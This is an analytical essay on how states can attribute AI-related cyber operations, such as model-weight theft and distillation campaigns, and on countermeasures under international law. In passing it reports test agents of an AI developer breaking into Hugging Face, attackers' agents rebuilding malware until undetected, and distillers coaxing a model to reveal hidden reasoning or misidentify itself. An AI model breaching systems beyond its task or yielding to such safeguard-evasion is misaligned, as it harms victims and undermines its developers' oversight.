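Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a group that used Claude to attack more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Anthropic could see how the group built its phishing sites, sorted stolen mailboxes and modified its malware. It also identified one operator as a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz". It judged the evidence consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had separately linked the group's hijacking of hotel Wi-Fi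 to Midnight Blizzard, so the attribution does not rest on Anthropic alone.

The same report accuses Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in those attributions. In the largest case, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

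Anthropic is the alleged victim, a competitor of the accused companies and the holder of the records. It also reports that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so pool membership alone is not enough to identify which company was using an account. Anthropic may well have other evidence that settles the matter, but outsiders would need the underlying records to check. Even if Anthropic has identified the right companies, it has not shown that the Chinese government directed them.

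Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, published technical indicators that other security teams can use. Anthropic did not say how much misuse it detects overall. David Agranovich, a former White House official who now works at Google, warns in the article that companies will stop disclosing such cases unless governments reward or require disclosure.

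Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal use of their products, which makes attackers who use those models harder to trace. If attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer has no records to report. After AI agents compromised at least 85 Taiwanese government accounts in July 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream could not determine which model the agents had used.

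AI also weakens some of the older clues. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign of state backing, but Anthropic says it is no longer a reliable one. One group in Anthropic's report found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, though two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A skilled intrusion may not have a human attacker at all. Otto (2026) reported in *OpenAI* that the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, came from another developer's test agents, not from a state.

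Malware comparisons become less useful when agents can rewrite the code. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and rebuilt the tools until they went undetected. Agents can also work through the night and write fluently in any major language, so working hours and spelling mistakes reveal less. But agents depend on accounts, payments and instructions that leave records, and investigators can also use AI to search those records and compare thousands of samples. Whoever can get the model provider's logs will often have the advantage.

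### How much a state must prove

Groups of government experts convened by the United Nations said in 2015 and 2021 that accusations of wrongful acts by states "should be substantiated". They added that an operation's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The case that CCTV promoted has this weakness. The groups' reports contain no binding duty to publish evidence and do not specify who must find the evidence sufficient.

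Britain and the United States maintain that international law does not require a state to publish its evidence before it blames another state or responds. Russia and China, which are often accused, have pressed for more proof. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that governments mention evidence or say how probable their conclusion is in only some of their official accusations.

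The best reason for governments to keep their evidence secret is that disclosure can destroy the source. If the United States had published what its malware collected inside North Korea, the hackers there would have looked for the malware. But governments make mistakes and sometimes have motives to accuse, which is the best reason for disclosure. Without seeing evidence, other states cannot sensibly join in sanctions, and the accused cannot answer the accusation.

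A government can often publish the technical findings and show the secret evidence to allies in confidence. The more severe its response, the more reason it has to do so, because countermeasures against the wrong state are unlawful.

International courts have no single standard of proof. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence lay, but the inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". In a 2007 genocide case between Bosnia and Serbia, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity.

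The 2003 *Oil Platforms* case is the closest parallel to tracing an operation to a state by matching its malware. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms after an American warship struck a mine in the Gulf, and claimed self-defence. Other mines found in the area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim.

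By that standard, the FBI's three public reasons for blaming North Korea in 2014 would probably not have been enough to justify force. The accounts and access records described in the 2018 complaint would make a much stronger case if a court accepted them as genuine. The published evidence about DeepSeek would be far too weak, because it does not identify the customer who ordered the attacks.

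## When a hacker's or company's conduct counts as the state's

Once State B has identified the people who copied a developer's weights, it can hold State A responsible only if they acted for State A in a way that the law recognises. A state answers for its own conduct, and ordinarily not for what its citizens and companies do. The main exceptions are in the Articles on State Responsibility, formally the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Four of them matter here:

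- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. If an officer of State A's army steals the weights in an official capacity, State B does not need to find an order.
- Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the state's law empowers to exercise public authority, while they are exercising it. A company with legal authority to intercept foreign communications for State A would qualify when it did that, but not when it hacked a rival for profit.
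- Article 8 covers people who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry out the conduct. Most disputes about freelance hackers and private companies arise here.
- Article 11 covers conduct that the state afterwards "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

Critics of Chinese technology companies often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The law does not satisfy Article 5 by itself, because it imposes a duty to help the state without granting the power to act in its name. It does make a company's obedience to an instruction more believable, but State B would still have to show that someone gave one.

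The classic case of adoption began in November 1979, when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not find that Iran had ordered the seizure, but it held that the occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and the Iranian authorities had decided to keep the hostages. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) distinguishes adoption from mere support or endorsement, so State A would not become responsible for a theft of weights just because a minister congratulated the thieves.

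### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 leaves open how much control a state must have, and two international courts have given different answers. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, merely because it had financed, trained and armed them. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for mines in Nicaraguan harbours, because the people who laid them were in its pay and acted on its instructions.

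In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice applied the same test to the massacre at Srebrenica. Serbia had paid Bosnian Serb officers and supplied their army, but the court required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred, and did not find it. A group that depends completely on a state can also count as one of its organs, but the Bosnian Serbs had kept too much independence to qualify.

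The UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had applied a less demanding test in its 1999 *Tadić* judgment. For an organised, hierarchical group, it required only "overall control", meaning that the state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity as well as pay or equip it. The state need not have ordered the particular act. For individuals and loose groups, the tribunal still required the state's specific instructions or later public approval.

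In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. It thought the test would make states responsible for too much, and that the *Tadić* tribunal had needed it only to decide whether a war was international. Antonio Cassese, one of the *Tadić* judges, disagreed. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007), he argued that the tribunal had deliberately applied the law of state responsibility because the law of war gave it no test of its own. He has a point about what the tribunal did, but a state that relies on overall control today is relying on a test that the principal UN court has rejected. The International Law Commission's commentary is also closer to the stricter test, since it requires the state to have directed or controlled the specific operation.

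Suppose that a hacking company in State A has stolen the weights. The tests give these results:

| What State B can prove | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| State A knew about the theft and did nothing | No | No |
| State A paid and equipped the company | No | Not by itself |
| State A also helped to plan the company's hacking in general | No | Yes, if the test extends to companies |
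| State A told the company to steal these weights | Yes, as an instruction | Yes |
| State A's officers ran the theft through the company | Yes | Yes |

To meet the stricter test, State B usually needs evidence from inside the operation, such as an order, a contract that names the target, or intercepted messages between an official and the hackers. It could prove overall control from a longer pattern of payments, joint planning and shared staff, without finding an order for the theft.

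### Six AI companies and what Beijing knew

The accusations in the distillation dispute do not reach either test. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. OpenAI made similar complaints, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A White House science office memorandum of 23 April, quoted by CNAS (2026), blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China". That phrase describes where the entities are based without linking them to the Chinese government. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

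The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (advisory AA26-251A, 8 September 2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cyber-defence agency. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They accused the six of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024, and listed the American models each had used.

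The agencies' list has at least one problem. They wrote that DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September. The agencies may simply have got the date wrong, and the discrepancy does not show that the accusation is false, but a court would still want the underlying records.

On the Chinese government's role, the agencies wrote "likely with Chinese government awareness" in their summary and "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government" in the section on attribution. In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, so even the government's awareness is probable rather than established. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies had offered no direct evidence of state direction, and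 The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* warned readers not to treat awareness as direction.

A company's conduct does not count as the state's merely because the government knew about it or encouraged it, since neither amounts to instruction or control. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the distillation as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by China's leaders. In *Nicaragua*, the United States had gone further and given the contras a manual that encouraged unlawful acts. The court held that producing and distributing the manual was wrong, but it did not treat the contras' abuses as American acts on that ground.

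Several kinds of evidence could close the gap:

- An order from a Chinese ministry telling a company to distil a particular American model.
- Messages showing that officials chose which abilities to extract, or ran the accounts and proxies.
- A government contract under which the company had to collect the outputs and hand them over.

Subsidies, a state shareholding or a national plan to overtake American AI would not be enough to attribute the company's distillation to China. They show that China wanted the result and perhaps helped the company generally, but not that it had any part in the distillation.

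An accusation about chip smuggling is closer to what the United States would need. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) reported that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had set up a working group under its head, Chen Yixin, partly to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. If that is right, the officers' own part in the smuggling is China's conduct under Article 4. But the International Court of Justice would assess each operation separately, so proof that the ministry helped to smuggle chips would not show that it was responsible for distillation.

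Showing that state institutions are interested in distillation would not help much either. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a paper in which researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China, a public university, tried to make distillation harder to detect, but someone would still have to connect that research to what the six companies did.

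Even linking the traffic to the companies requires caution. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* describes a large open market of "transfer stations", proxies that sell Chinese developers access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10 per cent of the official price. It argues that Anthropic and the White House mistook this market for a distillation operation designed by a few laboratories. Some proxies also keep their customers' exchanges with the models and sell them as training data, so a company could acquire millions of Claude's answers that it had never requested. A count of suspicious accounts does not rule this out, but the agencies may have evidence that does, since they tied particular models to particular companies.

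An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have argued that Washington uses the distillation issue to rally its agencies and legislators behind a common agenda. That may be true, but the allegations could still be true as well. The denials rule out attribution under Article 11, because China has not adopted conduct that it says did not happen.

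### Why distillation may not be an intrusion

Even if the United States proved that China had ordered the distillation, it would still have to show that the distillation breached an international obligation. If officers of State A opened the accounts themselves, paid for them and sent the model ten million questions, their conduct would be attributable to State A under Article 4. It would still not be obvious which rule State A had broken.

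The agencies wrote of "unauthorized access", which resembles the African Union's test for a violation of sovereignty, but they mostly described a breach of contract. The companies hid their locations and used ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions. Someone who gives a false address to get an account has deceived the developer, but the developer's server then responds as it would to any customer. That is different from using an administrator's stolen password to access the model's weights.

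Some of the methods are harder to treat as ordinary use. According to The Next Web, the companies prompted a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract reasoning that the developer meant to keep hidden. MiniMax also tried to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. A strict access rule might cover these attempts to get round a safeguard, but an effects test would not, because the model keeps working.

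Domestic law is not much clearer. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), an intellectual property specialist said that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. The American government can still act against the Chinese companies. Just Security has proposed export restrictions and sanctions, which would not require proof that China directed anyone.

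### QTFY and the sale of stolen data

American agencies have much stronger evidence of a state role in the case of QTFY, a hacking group they traced to a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 26 August 2026 that it had seized internet domains the group's tools depended on. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. The group is not known for attacking AI developers, but it scanned an American semiconductor company in 2024. A company like Nanjing Xinjiuwei could easily steal model weights.

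The Justice Department called QTFY "state-sponsored". On the same day, FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) called it "China-linked". (CNMF is the Cyber National Mission Force, a US military unit.) In October, FBI, CISA, NSA and partners' *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) described another firm, Integrity Technology Group, as a company "with links to the Chinese government" that "enables" hackers. None of these phrases has a fixed legal meaning, so the facts behind them matter more than the label.

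Those facts involve three different relationships. Brett Leatherman, an FBI official, said the company "sells stolen data and hacking services to Chinese military and intelligence agencies" (Greig, 2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*). The FBI, NSA and CNMF also found signs that Chinese government personnel in four places had themselves used QTRouter, the group's network for hiding where attacks come from.

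If officials used QTRouter to break into a network, the intrusion is China's act under Article 4, whoever built the tool. If an MSS unit hired the company to break into a named network, the company acted on instructions under Article 8. The second case is quite plausible, because the agencies reported that QTFY's members, some of them former soldiers, used their contacts to win contracts related to targeting critical infrastructure.

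If the company broke in on its own initiative, selling the data to a state afterwards does not make the intrusion the state's conduct. Article 8 concerns the relationship while the hackers are at work, and a buyer who appears later has neither instructed nor controlled them. The FBI has described a Chinese hacker, Yin, who wanted to "break into a big target" and hoped to earn enough from the stolen data to buy a car. An associate worked with an employee of i-Soon, a hacking company with MSS contracts, to sell data that Yin had stolen. Yin's motives suggest that he stole data in the hope of finding a buyer, even if the eventual buyer was an intelligence service.

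Buying stolen files in secret is not clearly adoption either, because State A has acknowledged nothing. The purchase is State A's own act, but no settled rule forbids a government from receiving stolen data. Repeated purchases can still be evidence that the state instructed the hackers. If an intelligence service bought a developer's code every month and complained when a delivery was late, a court could reasonably infer a standing order. If the service asked the hackers for that developer's weights and promised payment, that would be an instruction even if it left the method to them.

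The published record does not show which of these groups each of QTFY's intrusions belongs to. The agencies' timeline runs from 2018 to 2026 and includes the theft of data from more than 300 organisations in 2024, but it does not match each attack to a client. Greig adds that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government. China is therefore probably responsible for some of QTFY's intrusions, and the United States would have to show which ones. Beijing denies engaging in hacking, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026).

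### Due diligence as a fallback

A state that did not direct the hackers may still be responsible for letting them operate from its territory. In *Corfu Channel*, nobody proved who had laid the mines that damaged two British warships, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and did not warn the ships. The court held that every state has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States", which lawyers call due diligence. The breach is the state's own failure to act, so the control tests do not apply.

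Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that it does. UN expert groups have included a very similar voluntary norm in their recommendations to states. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and opinio juris to support a general obligation, and Britain has also declined to accept a specific rule.

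A state's "awareness" of hacking is not enough to attribute the hacking to that state, but a due diligence claim depends on this kind of fact. If the United States accepted a duty of due diligence, it could use the agencies' finding of awareness against China, but it would also have to act against hackers who attack other countries from American servers.

A host state's duty to stop an operation depends on more than knowledge. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* limits the duty to operations that have serious consequences for another state and would be unlawful if the host state carried them out itself. If China could lawfully distil Claude through ordinary accounts, it need not stop Alibaba from doing so. The case for applying the duty to QTFY is stronger, especially for intrusions that damaged or disrupted government systems. The United States has now publicly named the company and its domains, so China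 could hardly claim not to know if the same people resumed work from the same city.

The duty requires reasonable effort, not success, and a state that breaches it may owe less than one that ordered the operation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its separate treaty duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court refused to order compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the killing. A developer's home state could be denied compensation for the same reason if the hackers would probably have sold the weights even if the other state had tried to stop them.

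### Whether to loosen the control test

The argument for a looser test is that states can use hackers without supervising them closely. The *Nicaragua* test came from a war in which a government supplied rebels with weapons and money. An intelligence service can tell a company what it wants and pay on delivery, and any record of the arrangement will be in the service's own files. The overall control test would help State B because, in a case like QTFY, State B might have to prove only that the MSS helped to plan and coordinate the company's hacking, without identifying the client for every intrusion. It would not help against a freelancer like Yin, because *Tadić* keeps the stricter rule for individuals.

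A more radical reform would presume that a state controls hackers who have received its money or tools, and require the state to disprove it. An innocent government would have great trouble proving that it never gave an order, and a guilty one would produce whatever documents helped its case. In *Corfu Channel*, the court refused to shift the burden of proof merely because Albania controlled the waters.

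The United States, like China, could be wrongly blamed for a private company's conduct. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company did not notice for more than a week. If the victim had been a Chinese developer, China could have used a test based on government links, such as the former NSA head's seat on OpenAI's board, to attribute the accident to the United States. It would then have considered countermeasures against the United States lawful, even though it had found no government order and there was none.

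The overall control test would not make China responsible for the distillation campaigns either, since the American agencies have published no evidence that China helped to plan them. On the present record, China would be responsible only under a test that required no more than awareness of the campaigns. American developers, as CyberScoop points out, face lawsuits from artists and authors who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission. Since Washington knows about these accusations and some of the authors are foreign, the same test could make the United States responsible for its developers' conduct.

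A smaller and more useful change would be for courts to treat a contract to break into a class of targets, such as American AI developers, as an instruction that covers each break-in under the contract. The wording of Article 8 already allows this reading. State B would still have to obtain the contract or good evidence of its terms, but it would no longer have to show a separate order for each victim.

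## How necessity and proportionality are judged

Even if State A is responsible for an unlawful operation, State B's response must be necessary and proportionate. These terms mean different things in the law of countermeasures, the law of self-defence and human rights law, so a response can pass one test and fail another. The proportionality of attacks in wartime is a separate test, which concerns civilian harm and military advantage.

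### Three meanings of proportionality

Under Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility (not Article 51 of the UN Charter), a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The International Law Commission's commentary, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, explains that the comparison covers both economic harm and the principles at stake. In a dispute that went to arbitration in 1978, France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch aircraft in London on flights from the west coast. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which was economically harsher. The tribunal accepted the American response because France's refusal also threatened a policy that the United States had written into many other air agreements,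 though one arbitrator had serious doubts.

The principle at stake can also make a state's response disproportionate. In the dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia. But it held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

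States disagree about whether State B may go further if a proportionate response does not work. The United States, Ireland and Japan would take into account what is needed to make the other state comply, and Austria has suggested that necessity should be the true criterion. In a Chatham House paper, *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, Dias (2024) rejects this because it could legitimise excessive or punitive responses. The Commission also treats proportionality as a limit separate from necessity. That seems right, because otherwise State B could lawfully do more harm the more stubbornly the other state refused to comply.

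A response in self-defence is usually judged against what is needed to end the armed attack. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) treats necessity as a question of whether the victim has a reasonable alternative to force, though it need not try alternatives that would obviously fail. Proportionality then concerns how the victim uses force, including how long the response lasts, how far it extends and what it damages.

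The International Court of Justice has sometimes compared the response with the attack itself. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court considered it disproportionate to destroy two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft in response to the mining of one American warship, which did not sink and lost none of its crew. Roscini and most scholars prefer to compare the response with its defensive purpose, because a state might need more force to stop an attack than the attacker used. But the force must end when the attack does. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a state learns who shut down part of its power grid only after it has dealt with the disruption, so it no longer needs force to repel the attack.

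Under human rights law, a state that restricts someone's rights must have a legitimate aim, such as national security. The restriction must have a basis in law and be capable of achieving the aim. The UN Human Rights Committee has also required states to use the least intrusive means that would work, and to keep the burden proportionate to the interest they are protecting. Some rights, including the right not to be tortured, cannot be restricted for any aim. These rules protect only people to whom the state owes human rights duties, who may not include people abroad.

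### The conditions for countermeasures

States broadly agree that countermeasures exist. GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a report by Chinese and European scholars for a Geneva security institute, found both sides agreed that they have a basis in customary law. The details are more controversial. *Countermeasures*, a UN compilation of the Commission's commentary and later decisions, sets out these main conditions:

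- State A must already have committed an unlawful act against State B. State B may not act against a theft it merely expects.
- State B must call on State A to stop and to repair the injury. It must normally also announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, but it can act without notice if it urgently needs to preserve its rights.
- State B may suspend only obligations that it owes to State A. If its response also breaches an obligation to State C, it has no excuse against State C.
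- The response must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The effects must be reversible as far as possible. If two lawful measures would work and only one is reversible, State B should choose that one.

Countermeasures must aim to make State A comply, not to punish it, so State B must stop once State A has complied. State B can still take countermeasures after a theft is over, because State A may owe it reparation, which could include deleting the stolen weights and paying compensation. State B will find it harder to show that State A acted unlawfully in the first place. On the effects view of sovereignty, copying the weights probably breaks no rule, in which case State B has no right to take countermeasures, however large the loss.

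A demand to stop could warn State A to move its servers. According to a Chatham House paper, the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica would therefore waive the demand in exceptional, urgent cases. The paper would keep it, because even a general public condemnation can count as a demand and State B could act immediately afterwards. It also argues that State B may stop the breach directly, for instance by disabling the systems behind an attack, rather than only pressing State A to stop it.

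### When the response harms a company

The machines that State B disables may belong to a cloud company that had no part in the theft. The Commission accepts in its commentary that, as a side effect, a countermeasure can make companies lose business or even go bankrupt, and that they cannot complain if they have no rights of their own in the matter. But its example is a suspended trade agreement, and locking a company out of its own machines is much harder to describe as a side effect.

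Chatham House would let State B take countermeasures that affect private machines State A is using to commit the wrong, or that target a company whose conduct counts as State A's. A server that State A's officers used to extract the weights clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a private cluster that later runs the stolen model does, because the breach was the theft, and running a model is not in itself unlawful.

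Some companies have rights of their own. Mexico once defended a tax on soft drinks as a countermeasure against the United States under their trade agreement, NAFTA. In 2008 a tribunal hearing a claim by Corn Products International held that investors had separate rights under NAFTA, which Mexico could not override by acting against their government. A year earlier, another tribunal had found the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued its aim without harming protected investments. Investment treaties usually protect investments in the state that takes the measure, so they would be more relevant if State B seized a foreign developer's office on its own territory than if it disabled a cluster in State A.

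A developer cannot take countermeasures, because they excuse only a state's breach of an obligation to another state. If State B instructs the developer to break into State A's servers, the break-in counts as State B's conduct and must meet all the conditions for a countermeasure.

### Secret and collective countermeasures

Canada, Israel, Norway and the United States share Britain's view that the duty to give notice of cyber countermeasures should be flexible, according to the International cyber law: interactive toolkit. Chatham House would waive prior notice if giving it would defeat the countermeasure's purpose and the two states could still settle the dispute peacefully. Secrecy towards the public is easier to justify than secrecy towards State A, which has no reason to delete the weights if it does not know who disabled its cluster or why. Secrecy towards State A is less of a problem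 if State B deletes the weights itself, because State A then does not have to act.

An ally might have better hackers than State B, but states disagree about whether it could take countermeasures on State B's behalf. Delerue found in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* that by June 2025 only 11 of the 33 states with published positions had addressed countermeasures by uninjured states. Delerue distinguishes countermeasures taken at the victim's request from those that answer a breach of an obligation owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression. Estonia, Ireland and Costa Rica accept countermeasures at the victim's request, New Zealand is open to them, and France and Canada say current law does not permit them. Poland, Austria and Colombia accept countermeasures by uninjured states only for breaches of obligations owed to all states, and stealing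 a model would not ordinarily be such a breach.

Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that the present rule is unfair to states with few cyber capabilities, and that allies may already help in self-defence. However, the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that the acts it was considering could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by their victims. An ally can still offer lawful help. Canada would allow technical and legal assistance as long as the injured state decides how to respond. If states accept collective countermeasures, they will need to judge proportionality by the combined harm, because otherwise five allies could each inflict the maximum harm allowed to one state.

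### A worked example

Suppose State A's intelligence officers copy a model from a developer in State B and give it to a state laboratory. State A refuses to delete the copy or pay compensation. State B then remotely locks the laboratory's government-owned cluster for 30 days without damaging it. Assume the theft was unlawful. The figures are invented.

The cluster provides computing worth $1 million a day. The laboratory uses 80 per cent of it, hospitals 15 per cent and banks 5 per cent. The outage also costs the hospitals $600,000 a day in delays and temporary arrangements, and the banks $900,000 a day in failed payments and extra work.

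| Harm in State A | Calculation | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's lost computing | 80% × $1m × 30 | $24m |
| Hospitals' and banks' lost computing | 20% × $1m × 30 | $6m |
| Disruption at hospitals | $0.6m × 30 | $18m |
| Disruption at banks | $0.9m × 30 | $27m |
| Total | | $75m |

The hospitals and banks use a fifth of the cluster but suffer $51 million of the harm, or 68 per cent. A planner who looked only at their share of the computing would badly underestimate the spillover.

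In State B, the developer spends $15 million on investigating the theft and rebuilding its security. The model cost $120 million to train, and the developer expects to lose $400 million in profits to competitors that use the copy. State B could put the injury at $15 million if it counts only the response, $135 million if it adds the training cost, or $415 million if it instead adds the lost profits. State A's loss is five times the lowest figure, about 56 per cent of the middle one and about 18 per cent of the highest.

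As a countermeasure, the lock is probably excessive on the lowest figure and financially defensible on the other two. State B must also consider whose rights the lock affects, and the effect on patients weighs heavily against it. The fixed period is another problem. If State A complied on the fifth day, it would be unlawful for State B to keep the cluster offline after that. Ending the lock that day would limit the harm to $12.5 million.

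State B could not justify the lock as self-defence on any of these figures, because the theft was not an armed attack and locking the cluster would not repel it. If State A were using the cluster to run an operation that was killing people in State B, State B could disable the cluster for as long as it took to repel the attack, even if this did more financial harm than the attack. If three days were enough, the remaining 27 days of the lock would be disproportionate.

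The human rights test depends less on the size of the losses than on whether State B had a less harmful alternative. If State B could have locked only the laboratory's share, it did not need to cut off the hospitals, and the lock fails the test even if State B lost $415 million. The lock can therefore be commensurate with State B's injury and still violate the patients' rights, provided State B owes them any duty.

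### Changing the spillover and the certainty

If hospitals and banks used 60 per cent of the cluster and their disruption costs tripled, the harm in State A would rise to $165 million, more than the middle estimate of State B's injury. Self-defence would still be unavailable in every version below.

| Version | Harm in State A | As a countermeasure | Under human rights law, if it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
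| State B locks only the laboratory's share | $24m | Proportionate on the two higher estimates, arguable on the lowest | Probably passes |
| Hospitals and banks use 20% | $75m | Defensible on the two higher estimates, but the hospitals count against it | Fails if State B could have spared them |
| Hospitals and banks use 60% | $165m | Financially defensible only on the highest estimate, or perhaps on the middle one | Harder to justify |
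| Hospitals and banks use 20%, and State B foresees deaths | $75m and lives | Almost certainly unlawful, whatever State B lost | Almost certainly fails |

If the lock would foreseeably cause deaths, it would probably be a use of force as well as a threat to the right to life, and no financial loss could then justify it as a countermeasure.

The law does not, however, scale the permitted response to the victim's certainty about who stole the model. If State A did steal it, State B's response meets the requirement of a prior unlawful act even if State B was only 60 per cent sure. If State B was 95 per cent sure but wrong, the response is unlawful, although good faith might reduce its responsibility. In the toolkit's case of the two military officers, the victim state identified them only by breaking into the other state's networks. The analysis treats the break-in as a lawful countermeasure,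 which is odd because the victim could not have known who was responsible when it acted.

Even if State B guessed correctly, it could lose in court if it could not prove it was right. A cautious government would also consider the chance that it is wrong. The expected harm to an innocent state from the lock is $3.75 million if State B is 95 per cent sure, and $30 million if it is 60 per cent sure. State B therefore has more reason to choose a mild, reversible response when its evidence is weak.

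### What a stolen model is worth

The highest estimate of State B's injury is nearly 28 times the lowest, so the choice of valuation method can determine whether the response is lawful. Compensation under Article 36 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers financial damage, including lost profits if the claimant can establish them. The article has no special rule for a copied file whose owner still has the original.

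The cost of responding to the theft is the easiest figure to prove, but it leaves out the developer's loss of exclusive possession. The training cost reflects State A's savings better than State B's loss, since the developer does not have to train the model again. The training cost also becomes outdated quickly. If better methods would let State A train an equivalent model for half the price a year later, the theft has saved it correspondingly less.

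Lost profits come closest to the developer's real loss, but they depend on what would have happened without the theft. If State A's laboratory would have built an equally good model six months later, State B should count six months of lost sales, not sales over the model's whole commercial life. Another possible measure is a licence fee, and American courts can award a reasonable royalty in trade-secret cases. But if a developer would never sell its best weights to a foreign government, there is no market price on which to base the fee.

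A delayed training run raises similar problems. If State A poisons the data and the developer must repeat the run, the developer loses the money spent on extra computing. The value of the lost time depends on the competition, because a month's delay may matter much more if the nearest rival is a week behind than if it is a year behind.

Governments may care most about the strategic lead, which has no price. The tribunal in the Air France dispute accepted a "very approximative" comparison and gave weight to matters of policy, so State B can reasonably argue that money does not capture its whole injury. It should then apply the same method to State A, counting the lead that the laboratory loses in 30 days offline as well as the $24 million of computing. Otherwise a government could make almost any response look proportionate by counting its own strategic losses but only its rival's financial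 ones.

State B can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a response closely related to the original wrong, which the Commission considers more likely to be proportionate. Breaking into the laboratory's servers to delete the stolen weights would deprive State A only of what it took, whatever the weights are worth. Deleting them would not help if State A had hidden another copy.

### Stuxnet and narrow design

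Deleting one model from a shared cluster requires malware that can recognise its target. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread between Windows computers but interfered with machinery only where Siemens controllers ran motors through frequency converters from a Finnish and an Iranian manufacturer, at the high speeds typical of centrifuges.

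At Natanz, Stuxnet made some centrifuges spin too fast and others too slowly, while the control room's computers showed normal readings. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 centrifuges were destroyed and that Iran's nuclear programme lost a year, though analysts have disagreed about the length of the delay.

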